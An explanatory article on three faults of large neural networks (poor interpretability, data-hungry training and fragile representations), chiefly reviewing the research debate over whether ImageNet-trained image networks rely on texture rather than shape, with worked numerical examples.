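# Failure modes of large neural networks: poor interpretability, data-hungry training and non-robust representations

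## What large neural networks are, and what counts as a failure

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers design the series, and the program learns the numbers in it from training examples. Large networks have millions or billions of these numbers and outperform other methods on most tasks that involve images, text or sound. Researchers have reported the same three faults for as long as these networks have led. People cannot readily say how a network reaches an answer, training takes far more examples than a human learner needs, and what a network has learned can stop working when its inputs change.

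In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast neural networks with an older approach, in which people design both the symbols a program works on and the rules of inference it applies to them. With a network, people design a procedure that sets the strength of each connection. The first fault, poor interpretability, follows almost directly, because nobody chose any particular strength and so nobody can say what it is for.

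### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, each later layer works on the activations of the one before, and the last layer gives the output. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that the input produces.

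The *Nature* review *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) uses an example with dogs to explain why networks have many layers. Two photographs of Samoyeds, a white and rather wolf-like breed, can differ in nearly every pixel if the poses and settings differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position on similar backgrounds can look almost identical pixel by pixel. A single weighted sum of pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf, but a stack of layers can, because each layer may discard some irrelevant detail, such as position or lighting, and amplify some of what matters. In image networks, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects.

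Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats.

An imaginary cow detector with two weights can illustrate one training step. Its inputs are x₁, the share of a cow's outline in view, and x₂, the share of the background that is grass. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should be 1 for a cow and 0 otherwise, and the loss is ½(score − correct answer)². Both weights start at zero. The first training picture shows a cow half hidden in a meadow, so x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1 and the correct answer is 1. The score is 0 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient for each weight is the error (score − correct answer) times that weight's input, which gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for w₁ and −1 × 1 = −1 for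 w₂. With a step size of 0.4, w₁ rises to 0.2 and w₂ to 0.4. The score on the same picture is now 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.125. The grass weight grew twice as much as the outline weight only because its input was twice as large.

In a network with many layers, the calculations are longer but of the same kind. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output layer backwards to get the gradient for every weight. In practice, the program averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights, and moves on to the next batch until the average loss stops falling. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues described systems with hundreds of millions of weights. Models have grown since, but Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that the current leading models still use all the core ideas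 of the small textbook network.

### Three types of network, and ImageNet

In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. All the units in one map share the same weights, so the map applies one small detector at every position in the image. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring activations, so small shifts in position matter less. The design is based on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in any other. Convolutional networks came to dominate image recognition after 2012, when AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, almost halved the error rate of earlier methods.

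The vision transformer makes fewer assumptions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut a picture into square patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network built for text, as if they were the words of a sentence. A transformer's main operation is attention, in which the network calculates how much weight to give every other patch when updating each one, and mixes in their information accordingly. The weights depend on the picture, and a patch can draw on any other patch, not just its neighbours.

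A language model is usually a transformer too. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token, and the loss measures how poor its predictions are. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and training can use enormous quantities of writing. Developers then adapt the model to follow instructions and perform tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes multimodal models, which accept images, video or sound along with text and reply in text.

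Much of the evidence on all three faults comes from one collection of photographs, ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe it as 14,197,122 pictures sorted under 21,841 concepts. Researchers mostly use the name for a smaller part of the collection, the thousand categories and roughly 1.3 million training pictures of a yearly contest that began in 2010. The contest pictures came from Flickr and other search engines. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives the winning error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017; Russakovsky and colleagues put human error at 5.1%. However, people chose to take these pictures, and Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, note that photographers favour well-lit, well-focused subjects in the centre of the frame.

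Large neural networks have long done more than sort photographs. Yang and colleagues list models that hold long conversations, write a web page's code from a picture of a sketch, edit photographs on request and generate realistic video. Birchfield's textbook is itself an example of what these models can do. According to its preface, Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, produced the book in a month from course notes that AI had also written. The book has 44 chapters with working code, and Birchfield takes little credit beyond the prompting. The three faults therefore occur in systems that already do skilled work, and a finding about AlexNet is only of historical interest until someone repeats it on a current model.

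### Why a good test score can hide a fault

Researchers normally split a collection of examples at random, train a network on one part and test it on the other. This test can reveal overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind. It cannot show whether the network relies on a rule that holds throughout the collection but not outside it.

The cow detector has such a rule. Each further step on the meadow picture halves the remaining error, and the weights settle at 0.4 for outline and 0.8 for grass. Suppose that a score above 0.5 counts as "cow", that every cow in the collection stands half hidden in a meadow, and that the pictures without cows contain no grass. Then the detector is right on every training and test picture. But it misses a cow in full view on a beach, which scores 0.4, and mistakes an empty meadow, which scores 0.8, for a cow.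 Weights of 2 and 0 would have fitted the collection just as well. They would also have classified both new pictures correctly, giving the cow on the beach a score of 2 and the empty meadow 0, even though 2 overshoots the ideal of 1.

Moving from the meadow collection to beaches is a distribution shift: a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) gives the formal version, in which training examples come from one joint probability distribution over inputs and answers, and the later examples from another. Grass is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so elsewhere. (A cue is any property of the input that can reveal the answer.)

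In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word "shortcut" for the whole decision rule, and they produced one on purpose. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed. It had learned to use location, where a person would have used shape. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut because it applies the same detectors everywhere, so the shortcuts a network can learn depend on its design as well as its data. Animals can learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a colleague's story of rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of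 a maze's walls until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

The stars and moons are a toy example, but Beery and colleagues measured a natural shift using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. From a set of 20 cameras in the American Southwest, they trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten on different days and at nine new locations. Excluding empty frames, error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the species were the same and their overall mix was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. Background is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and lighting and camera type also vary between locations. The dataset is still in use, and *WildIng* (2026)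 reports tests of a wildlife model on it and on pictures from the Serengeti.

### The three faults

Poor interpretability, or opacity, means that even people with full access to a network cannot explain how it reaches its answers in a way they could use and check. A company that withholds its weights could end the secrecy by publishing them, but the weights would be no easier to understand. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had access to every activation of AlexNet. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit and found that these had something recognisable in common. The images that most strongly activated random mixtures of units seemed just as closely related. This suggests that units are not the natural parts into which to divide a network, although the comparison was made by eye and covered only the images that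 produced the strongest activations. Later work on superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons, offers one explanation.

The second fault concerns data efficiency, which is how little training data a method needs to reach a given level of performance. People often confuse it with compute efficiency, which is how little calculation a method needs, and a claim of "efficient training" could refer to either. The vision transformer, for example, needed more data than convolutional networks but less computation. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures alone, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023); after training on much larger collections, it matched or beat them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it reached such results with substantially less computation.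 Beery and colleagues wrote in 2018 that learning algorithms were "dramatically less data-efficient than humans", but they took this from earlier work and did not measure it. Researchers have since quantified data efficiency for machines using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and amount of data.

The third failure is fragility. A network is fragile when its error rises because of a change that leaves the right answer the same and would give a person little trouble. This differs from ordinary error, such as a mistake on a camera-trap picture so blurred, dark or full of bush that biologists need a neighbouring frame to identify the animal. In the camera-trap trial, the 19% error at familiar places is ordinary error, and the extra 22 points at new places measure fragility. A model's accuracy does not determine how fragile it is. The phrase "non-robust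 representations" refers to the cause of fragility, which is that patterns inside the network depend on cues that do not last.

Poor interpretability and non-robust representations entered the modern literature together. Szegedy and colleagues wrote in one abstract that networks learn "uninterpretable solutions" and that the mapping from input to output is "fairly discontinuous". Their evidence for the discontinuity was adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong.

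### The kinds of evidence

Some researchers build images in which two cues disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and record which cue the network's answer follows. This isolates a cue, but the images are artificial, so a preference found there may not govern answers on ordinary photographs. Others search for the smallest change that causes an error. A successful search proves that a failing input exists but doesn't show how often one would occur without a search, and Szegedy and colleagues described theirs as hard to find by random sampling. Comparisons across test sets use natural pictures and can cover many models at once, but a new test set usually differs from the old one in several ways, as the new camera sites did.

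Case reports from hospitals and roads describe systems in real use, but people report the failures they notice and seldom know how many uses went without incident. Training trials are a better guide to causes, because researchers change one part of training and compare the results. Large models are expensive to train, so most trials use small ones, and a remedy that works on them may fail on a model a thousand times larger.

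Studies that inspect a network's internals depend on someone's judgement of what a unit or pattern responds to, and the random mixtures of Szegedy and colleagues show how easily people can find meaning. Mathematical theory offers certainty, but only within its assumptions. Zhao (2026) describes these limits openly in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A theorem about very wide networks whose internal features barely change may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features. A robustness guarantee may assume a set of permitted changes that does not cover natural shifts, and a scaling law may summarise measurements without giving their cause.

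## Experiments with images whose shape and texture disagree

By 2020, many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects mainly by surface texture, while people rely on shape. This offered a simple explanation for the networks' fragility, because noise, rain and snow disturb an object's texture more than its shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) supplied the main evidence in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture indicate different objects. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since disputed both the test and the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

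### Two explanations of how networks recognise objects

LeCun and colleagues described the older view in 2015: a network's layers build up from edges to whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis. Some evidence supported it. Visualisations showed that later layers often respond to object parts. One study also found that networks, like children, classify objects by shape more than by colour, but this doesn't show whether they rely more on shape or on texture.

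The texture hypothesis is that a network relies more on texture than on overall shape. "Texture" here means a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or a crowd of bottles, but not a single bottle. "Shape" means all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks with no access to overall shape to test whether local detail could be enough to classify images. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 detectors in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 1-by-1 detectors, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square patch of the picture. The resulting network, called a BagNet, scores every patch for each of ImageNet's thousand categories, averages the scores over all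 the patches, and picks the category with the highest average. The positions of the patches don't affect the average, so a picture of five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

BagNets performed well even with small patches. The usual measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. Random guessing would score 0.5%. On pictures 224 pixels wide, a BagNet with 33-by-33-pixel patches reached 87.6%, and one with 17-by-17 patches reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-by-9 patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

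Because the network's answer is a sum of patch scores, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches produced it. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, since anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their text and so confused them with printed T-shirts.

BagNets show that local cues are enough for most of ImageNet, but ordinary networks could still solve the task differently. Brendel and Bethge found signs that VGG-16, an older network, works much like a BagNet. When they scrambled images to keep local detail but destroy overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though the task became much harder for people. VGG-16 also combined little information across distances of more than 30 pixels. Deeper, more accurate networks combined more, so they resembled BagNets less.

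### Why silhouettes and line drawings could not settle it

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cats, elephants, bicycles, clocks and knives. They made greyscale copies, solid black silhouettes and edge drawings from these photographs, and added 48 pictures of texture alone, three per category.

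People and four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) recognised nearly all the original, greyscale and texture pictures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

That result fits the texture hypothesis, but line drawings are also a large distribution shift for networks trained on photographs, and that shift, rather than the missing texture, could have caused the errors. A better test would use images that look more like photographs and whose shape and texture indicate different objects.

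### How style transfer puts elephant skin on a cat

Geirhos and colleagues made their conflict images with style transfer, a method from *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016). The method takes two pictures, here a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, and produces a third with the layout of the first and the texture of the second.

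The method uses a trained network to measure both properties. For layout, it compares activations in the higher layers position by position. For texture, it uses a summary called the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of detectors responds together, wherever in the picture that happens. If Fᵢₖ is the activation of detector i at position k, the entry for detectors i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

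Suppose a wrinkle detector has activations of 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and a grey detector has activations of 3, 0 and 1 at the same positions. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 7. Swapping the first two positions changes the activations to 0, 2, 1 and 0, 3, 1, but the entry is still 7. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains that a description of texture needs to discard location in this way because a texture is the same everywhere.

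*Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) describes the remaining steps. The program starts with an image of random noise and calculates two losses. The content loss adds up the squared differences between the new image's activations and the cat's, and the style loss does the same for the Gram matrices of the new image and the elephant skin. The program then adjusts the image's pixels to reduce both losses at once, while the network's weights stay fixed.

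In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-50 gave an image of elephant skin an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant, and an image of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. For an image that combined the cat's shape with the elephant skin's texture, the network's top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%).

### The trials and the shape-bias score

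Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations of the 160 objects and 48 textures, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image could not be explained by a failure to recognise either source picture.

Each human trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a noise pattern for another 200. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the brain's visual system, since these networks process an image in a single forward pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told participants to choose the category they saw, to guess if unsure, and that there was "no right or wrong answer". For the networks, they mapped ImageNet's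 thousand categories onto the same 16.

Across nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials. Only ten of them saw the conflict images with neutral instructions, but each of those ten classified all 1,280 images.

The score leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture. For the other 1,200, it is

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

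*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 matched the shape on 11.7% of the 1,200 images, or about 140, and the texture on 48.4%, or about 581. Its shape bias is therefore 140 ÷ (140 + 581), or about 19%. This calculation leaves out the other 479 answers, such as "clock" for a cat with elephant skin, which matched neither cue, so the score describes only about 60% of the network's answers. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

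People scored 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks chose texture more often than shape. The gap between people and networks is too large to depend on the details of any one model, but the ranking of the networks is less certain. The AlexNet and VGG-16 tested here were built with the software package Caffe, and Hermann and colleagues point out that versions built with PyTorch, a different package, scored only 25.3% and 9.2%.

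When Geirhos and colleagues told ten more people to ignore texture, their answers were almost exactly the same as the first group's. Another ten, told to ignore shape, still gave a large share of shape answers. That may partly be because the textures were hard to make out. Hermann and colleagues calculated that the people trying to name the texture were right only 14.2% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. The human score could therefore reflect what people can make out in a fifth of a second as well as what they prefer.

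In another check, 32 people classified images made without style transfer, by filling silhouettes with a texture. The participants still favoured shape, while the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before. Texture bias also appeared in very deep, very wide and very compact networks, and in one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

### Retraining a network on stylised pictures

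If training on ImageNet favors texture, a network trained on pictures with misleading textures should learn shape instead. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur kept its outline and label, but its surface might now be brushstrokes that didn't help identify it.

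Adjusting more than a million pictures from noise would have taken far too long, so they used a faster method from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. This method passes the photograph and the painting through the first layers of a trained network. It then rescales each detector's activations on the photograph, x, to match the average μ and spread σ of the same detector's activations on the painting, y:

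AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) ÷ σ(x) + μ(y)

For example, suppose a detector's activations average 2 with a spread of 1 on the photograph, and average 5 with a spread of 3 on the painting. A position with an activation of 3 is one spread above the photograph's average, so its new value is one spread above the painting's average, or 8. Positions that stood out in the photograph still stand out, which preserves the layout. A second network then turns the adjusted activations back into a picture. This method differs from the one used to make the conflict images, which also reduced the risk that a network would do well on the test only because it had got used to one style-transfer program.

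BagNets were used to check whether the repainting had removed local cues. The version with 9-by-9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ImageNet but only 1.4% on stylised pictures, and training on stylised pictures raised that to just 10.0%. The same training raised an ordinary ResNet-50 from 16.4% to 79.0%. Some local cues remained, however, since a BagNet with 33-by-33-pixel patches reached 48.9% after the same training.

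Training on stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from the ImageNet data rather than the network's design. The retrained network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs without further training on them. However, it had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so stylised pictures alone did not produce that figure.

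They also trained versions on both collections and compared them on other tasks. In the table, accuracy counts only the network's first choice. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and labels objects in the Pascal VOC dataset. Corruption error is an average over 15 kinds of simulated damage, including noise, blur and bad weather.

| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
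|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained on both collections and then again on ImageNet raised the detection score from 70.7 to 75.1. The network with 81% shape bias was a different one, trained only on stylised pictures. It was no better at detection than the original and much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

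The results on damaged pictures are also mixed. In a separate set of tests, the network trained only on stylised pictures came close to human performance and beat the original on every distortion except blur, including added noise and changes in contrast. It had not trained on any of these distortions. To explain the result for blur, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges, which blurring removes. On the 15 kinds of damage in the table, the same network did better than the original with noise but worse with brightness changes, image compression and three of the four kinds of blur, so its average was slightly worse. Training on both collections improved results for 13 of the 15 kinds.

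Geirhos and colleagues credited the gains in robustness to shape. But the largest overall gain came from mixing the two collections, not from the network they had shown to be strongly shape-biased, so the gains may have another explanation. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, later credited the variety of styles and called the shape bias a by-product.

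### Where the texture bias comes from

Training on stylised pictures could reverse the bias towards texture, but it didn't show which part of ordinary training had produced that bias. Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of a different letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letter. These networks can evidently learn shape when they are trained with shape labels.

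One cause of the networks' reliance on texture is the random cropping of training images. Programs usually cut a random piece covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and enlarge it to the standard size. A small piece of a cat may contain plenty of fur but little of the cat's outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and that of three other networks also rose. But ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

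Data augmentation that changed the pictures' appearance had a larger effect. During training, the pictures were randomly recoloured, blurred and given added noise. Hermann and colleagues argue that people see objects under far more varied lighting than is found in the well-lit photographs in most datasets. Together, the three changes raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the picture then raised it to 48.7%, applying the changes more often raised it to 55.2%, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%. The final network matched the shape on 38.3% of the conflict images, up from 11.7%, so the higher score reflects an increase in shape answers. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 71.1%.

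The training objective mattered less. Some networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help with the rotation task, which raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%. Shape bias rose mainly because texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8% of images, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. Many of the lost texture answers became answers that matched neither cue.

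A second label-free method, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same picture. It produced a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with ordinary labels and the same alterations scored 40.4%, which suggests that SimCLR's shape bias came from the alterations rather than the training objective.

Network design also had a small effect. Replacing convolution with attention limited to nearby positions gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a similar convolutional network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the training data, including how images are cropped and altered, mattered most.

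They also found that networks that classify by texture still contain a lot of information about shape. They froze AlexNet's weights and trained a simple classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of a conflict image from the network's activations. At the last convolutional layer, the classifier identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. Shape was harder to recover from the later layers, which produce AlexNet's answer. A low shape-bias score therefore describes which cue decides the answer, but the network's representations may contain much more information about shape than its answers reflect.

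## Later experiments that re-test the texture finding

The shape-bias score depends on one set of images and one way of counting answers, and researchers have since found problems with both. Newer tests blur or scramble one cue at a time, show each cue in a separate picture, or build two different animals from the same pieces. Texture matters less in these tests than it seemed to in 2018, but many networks still make poor use of the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

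### Objections to the conflict images

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, so a cat with elephant skin also has a background of elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues point out that convolutional networks combine local evidence from every position, which gives the texture category an advantage that doesn't depend on the network preferring texture.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by removing the background texture from the images. The objects kept their outlines and their misleading surfaces, yet shape-bias scores rose substantially across 86 networks. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures does. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has learned more about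 shape.

The textures also carry other cues. In one image, the chair texture applied to a boat includes colours, contours and recognisable parts of chairs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the categories networks recognised best by texture overlapped with those they recognised best from shape alone, which should not happen if the textures contained no shape information. The relative strength of shape and texture also varies between images. A keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard, so the answer "elephant" is weak evidence of a texture bias.

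The experiment's design may have biased the human participants toward shape. The icons they clicked on were silhouettes, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that an unsure participant would match the outline in the picture to one of the icons.

Other objections concern how the shape-bias score is calculated. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second network names each ten times as often. The score can also rise because the network names the texture less often, as happened with the rotation task.

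Limiting the possible answers to 16 broad categories also changes the shape-bias score. If a network shown an image with a cat's shape ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, removing "rabbit" from the list turns a mistake into a shape answer. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21% when every category was allowed. With the restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%. Shape bias therefore rose from 16% to 40% for the same networks and images. The measure is still used, for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a trial of training modelled on how human sight develops.

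### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the cue conflict with a simpler test, measuring how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is damaged. They took 50 ordinary photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the pieces are about 75 pixels across in the first case and 37 in the second. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing fine patterns while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

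Twenty people viewed the pictures with the same timing as in the 2018 experiment, but this time they chose from an alphabetical list of written category names and could also answer "not clear". Each person saw only one version of a picture, so nobody could recognise a scrambled picture from having seen the original.

The table shows what share of each model's accuracy on the original pictures remained after each change. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional design, MobileNetV3 is a small network for phones, and CLIP is trained by matching pictures with captions.

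| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
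| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter removed fine texture, 83% when the large pieces were shuffled, and only 28% when the small pieces were shuffled. A network that worked mainly by texture should have lost the most accuracy with the filter. The shuffling results suggest that ResNet-50 relies on structures between about a sixth and a third of the picture's width, such as a head or a wheel, and much less on how those parts fit together.

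The same architecture, ResNet-50, kept 62% after a modern training procedure that ran longer and altered the pictures in more varied ways, so dependence on local shape is not built into the architecture. However, some modern procedures also blank out or paste over patches of the training pictures, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped those networks with the shuffled test images.

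The table compares shape and texture using treatments of unequal strength. In a check of the methods, the filter left about 52% of the fine detail measured as texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the edge structure measured as shape. The shuffle's greater strength could explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%.

Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same grid lines on unshuffled pictures. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while shuffling cut it to 7%. The false edges therefore explain part of the drop, but not most of it.

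The choice of photographs also matters, because a ResNet-50 had classified nearly all of them with high confidence. Across all thousand ImageNet categories, filtering out texture left an average of 62% of the original accuracy rather than 80%, so texture matters more for harder images. Shuffling small pieces of the images left 24%, and it reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88% of the categories. Corn, guacamole and stone walls were among the categories least affected by shuffling.

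The gap between people and the best convolutional networks depends partly on a scoring rule. An answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable answer instead, ConvNeXtV2's score on local shape rose from 65% to 75%, close to the human 76%. The basic ResNet-50's score rose only to 36%.

### Medical and satellite images

The cues a network uses also depend on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite collections, then removed the same cues. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, which included blood cells, tissue samples and skin marks. The exception was a set of chest X-rays that had no colour to begin with. Reducing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect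 on skin marks and retinas.

Networks trained on satellite images depended on texture more than the others did, and on colour as well. This makes sense for categories such as farmland and residential areas, which have a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the harm from removing texture or colour, by as much as 20% in some cases. In these fields, a preference for texture may suit the task, and training a network to ignore texture could make the network worse.

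### Showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues compared shape and texture without putting the two in conflict. Their test, REFINED-BIAS, uses 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape (such as hourglasses and clocks) and ten with a distinctive surface (such as strawberries and brain coral). They collected 300 photographs per category. They made shape images by separating the object from its background, blurring its interior and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They made texture images by cutting patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranging them. People then removed the images that had not worked.

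Eighty-eight volunteers checked the images, 66 with the new set and 22 with the old one. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Agreement on shape was 0.98 for the new images and 0.73 for the old ones, while agreement on texture was 0.80 for the new and 0.29 for the old. People correctly named 87% of the new textures but only 42% of the old ones. The new task was easier by design, because each picture contained one cue and the older pictures required two answers. Even so, agreement of 0.29 is low for a cue that is supposed to be plainly visible.

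The new score gives credit for near misses. Kim and colleagues rank all of a network's possible answers, divide one by the rank of the correct answer, and average the results across images. If the correct answer came first, second and fourth on three images, the network would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.58. They score shape and texture separately, which shows whether a network is good at both or neither.

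A standard ResNet-50 scored almost the same for shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), whereas texture made up more than three-quarters of its shape-or-texture answers on the conflict images. This result applies to categories chosen for a strong shape or a strong surface. It shows that ResNet-50 can recognise each cue when it appears alone, but not which it would rely on more in an ordinary photograph that contains both.

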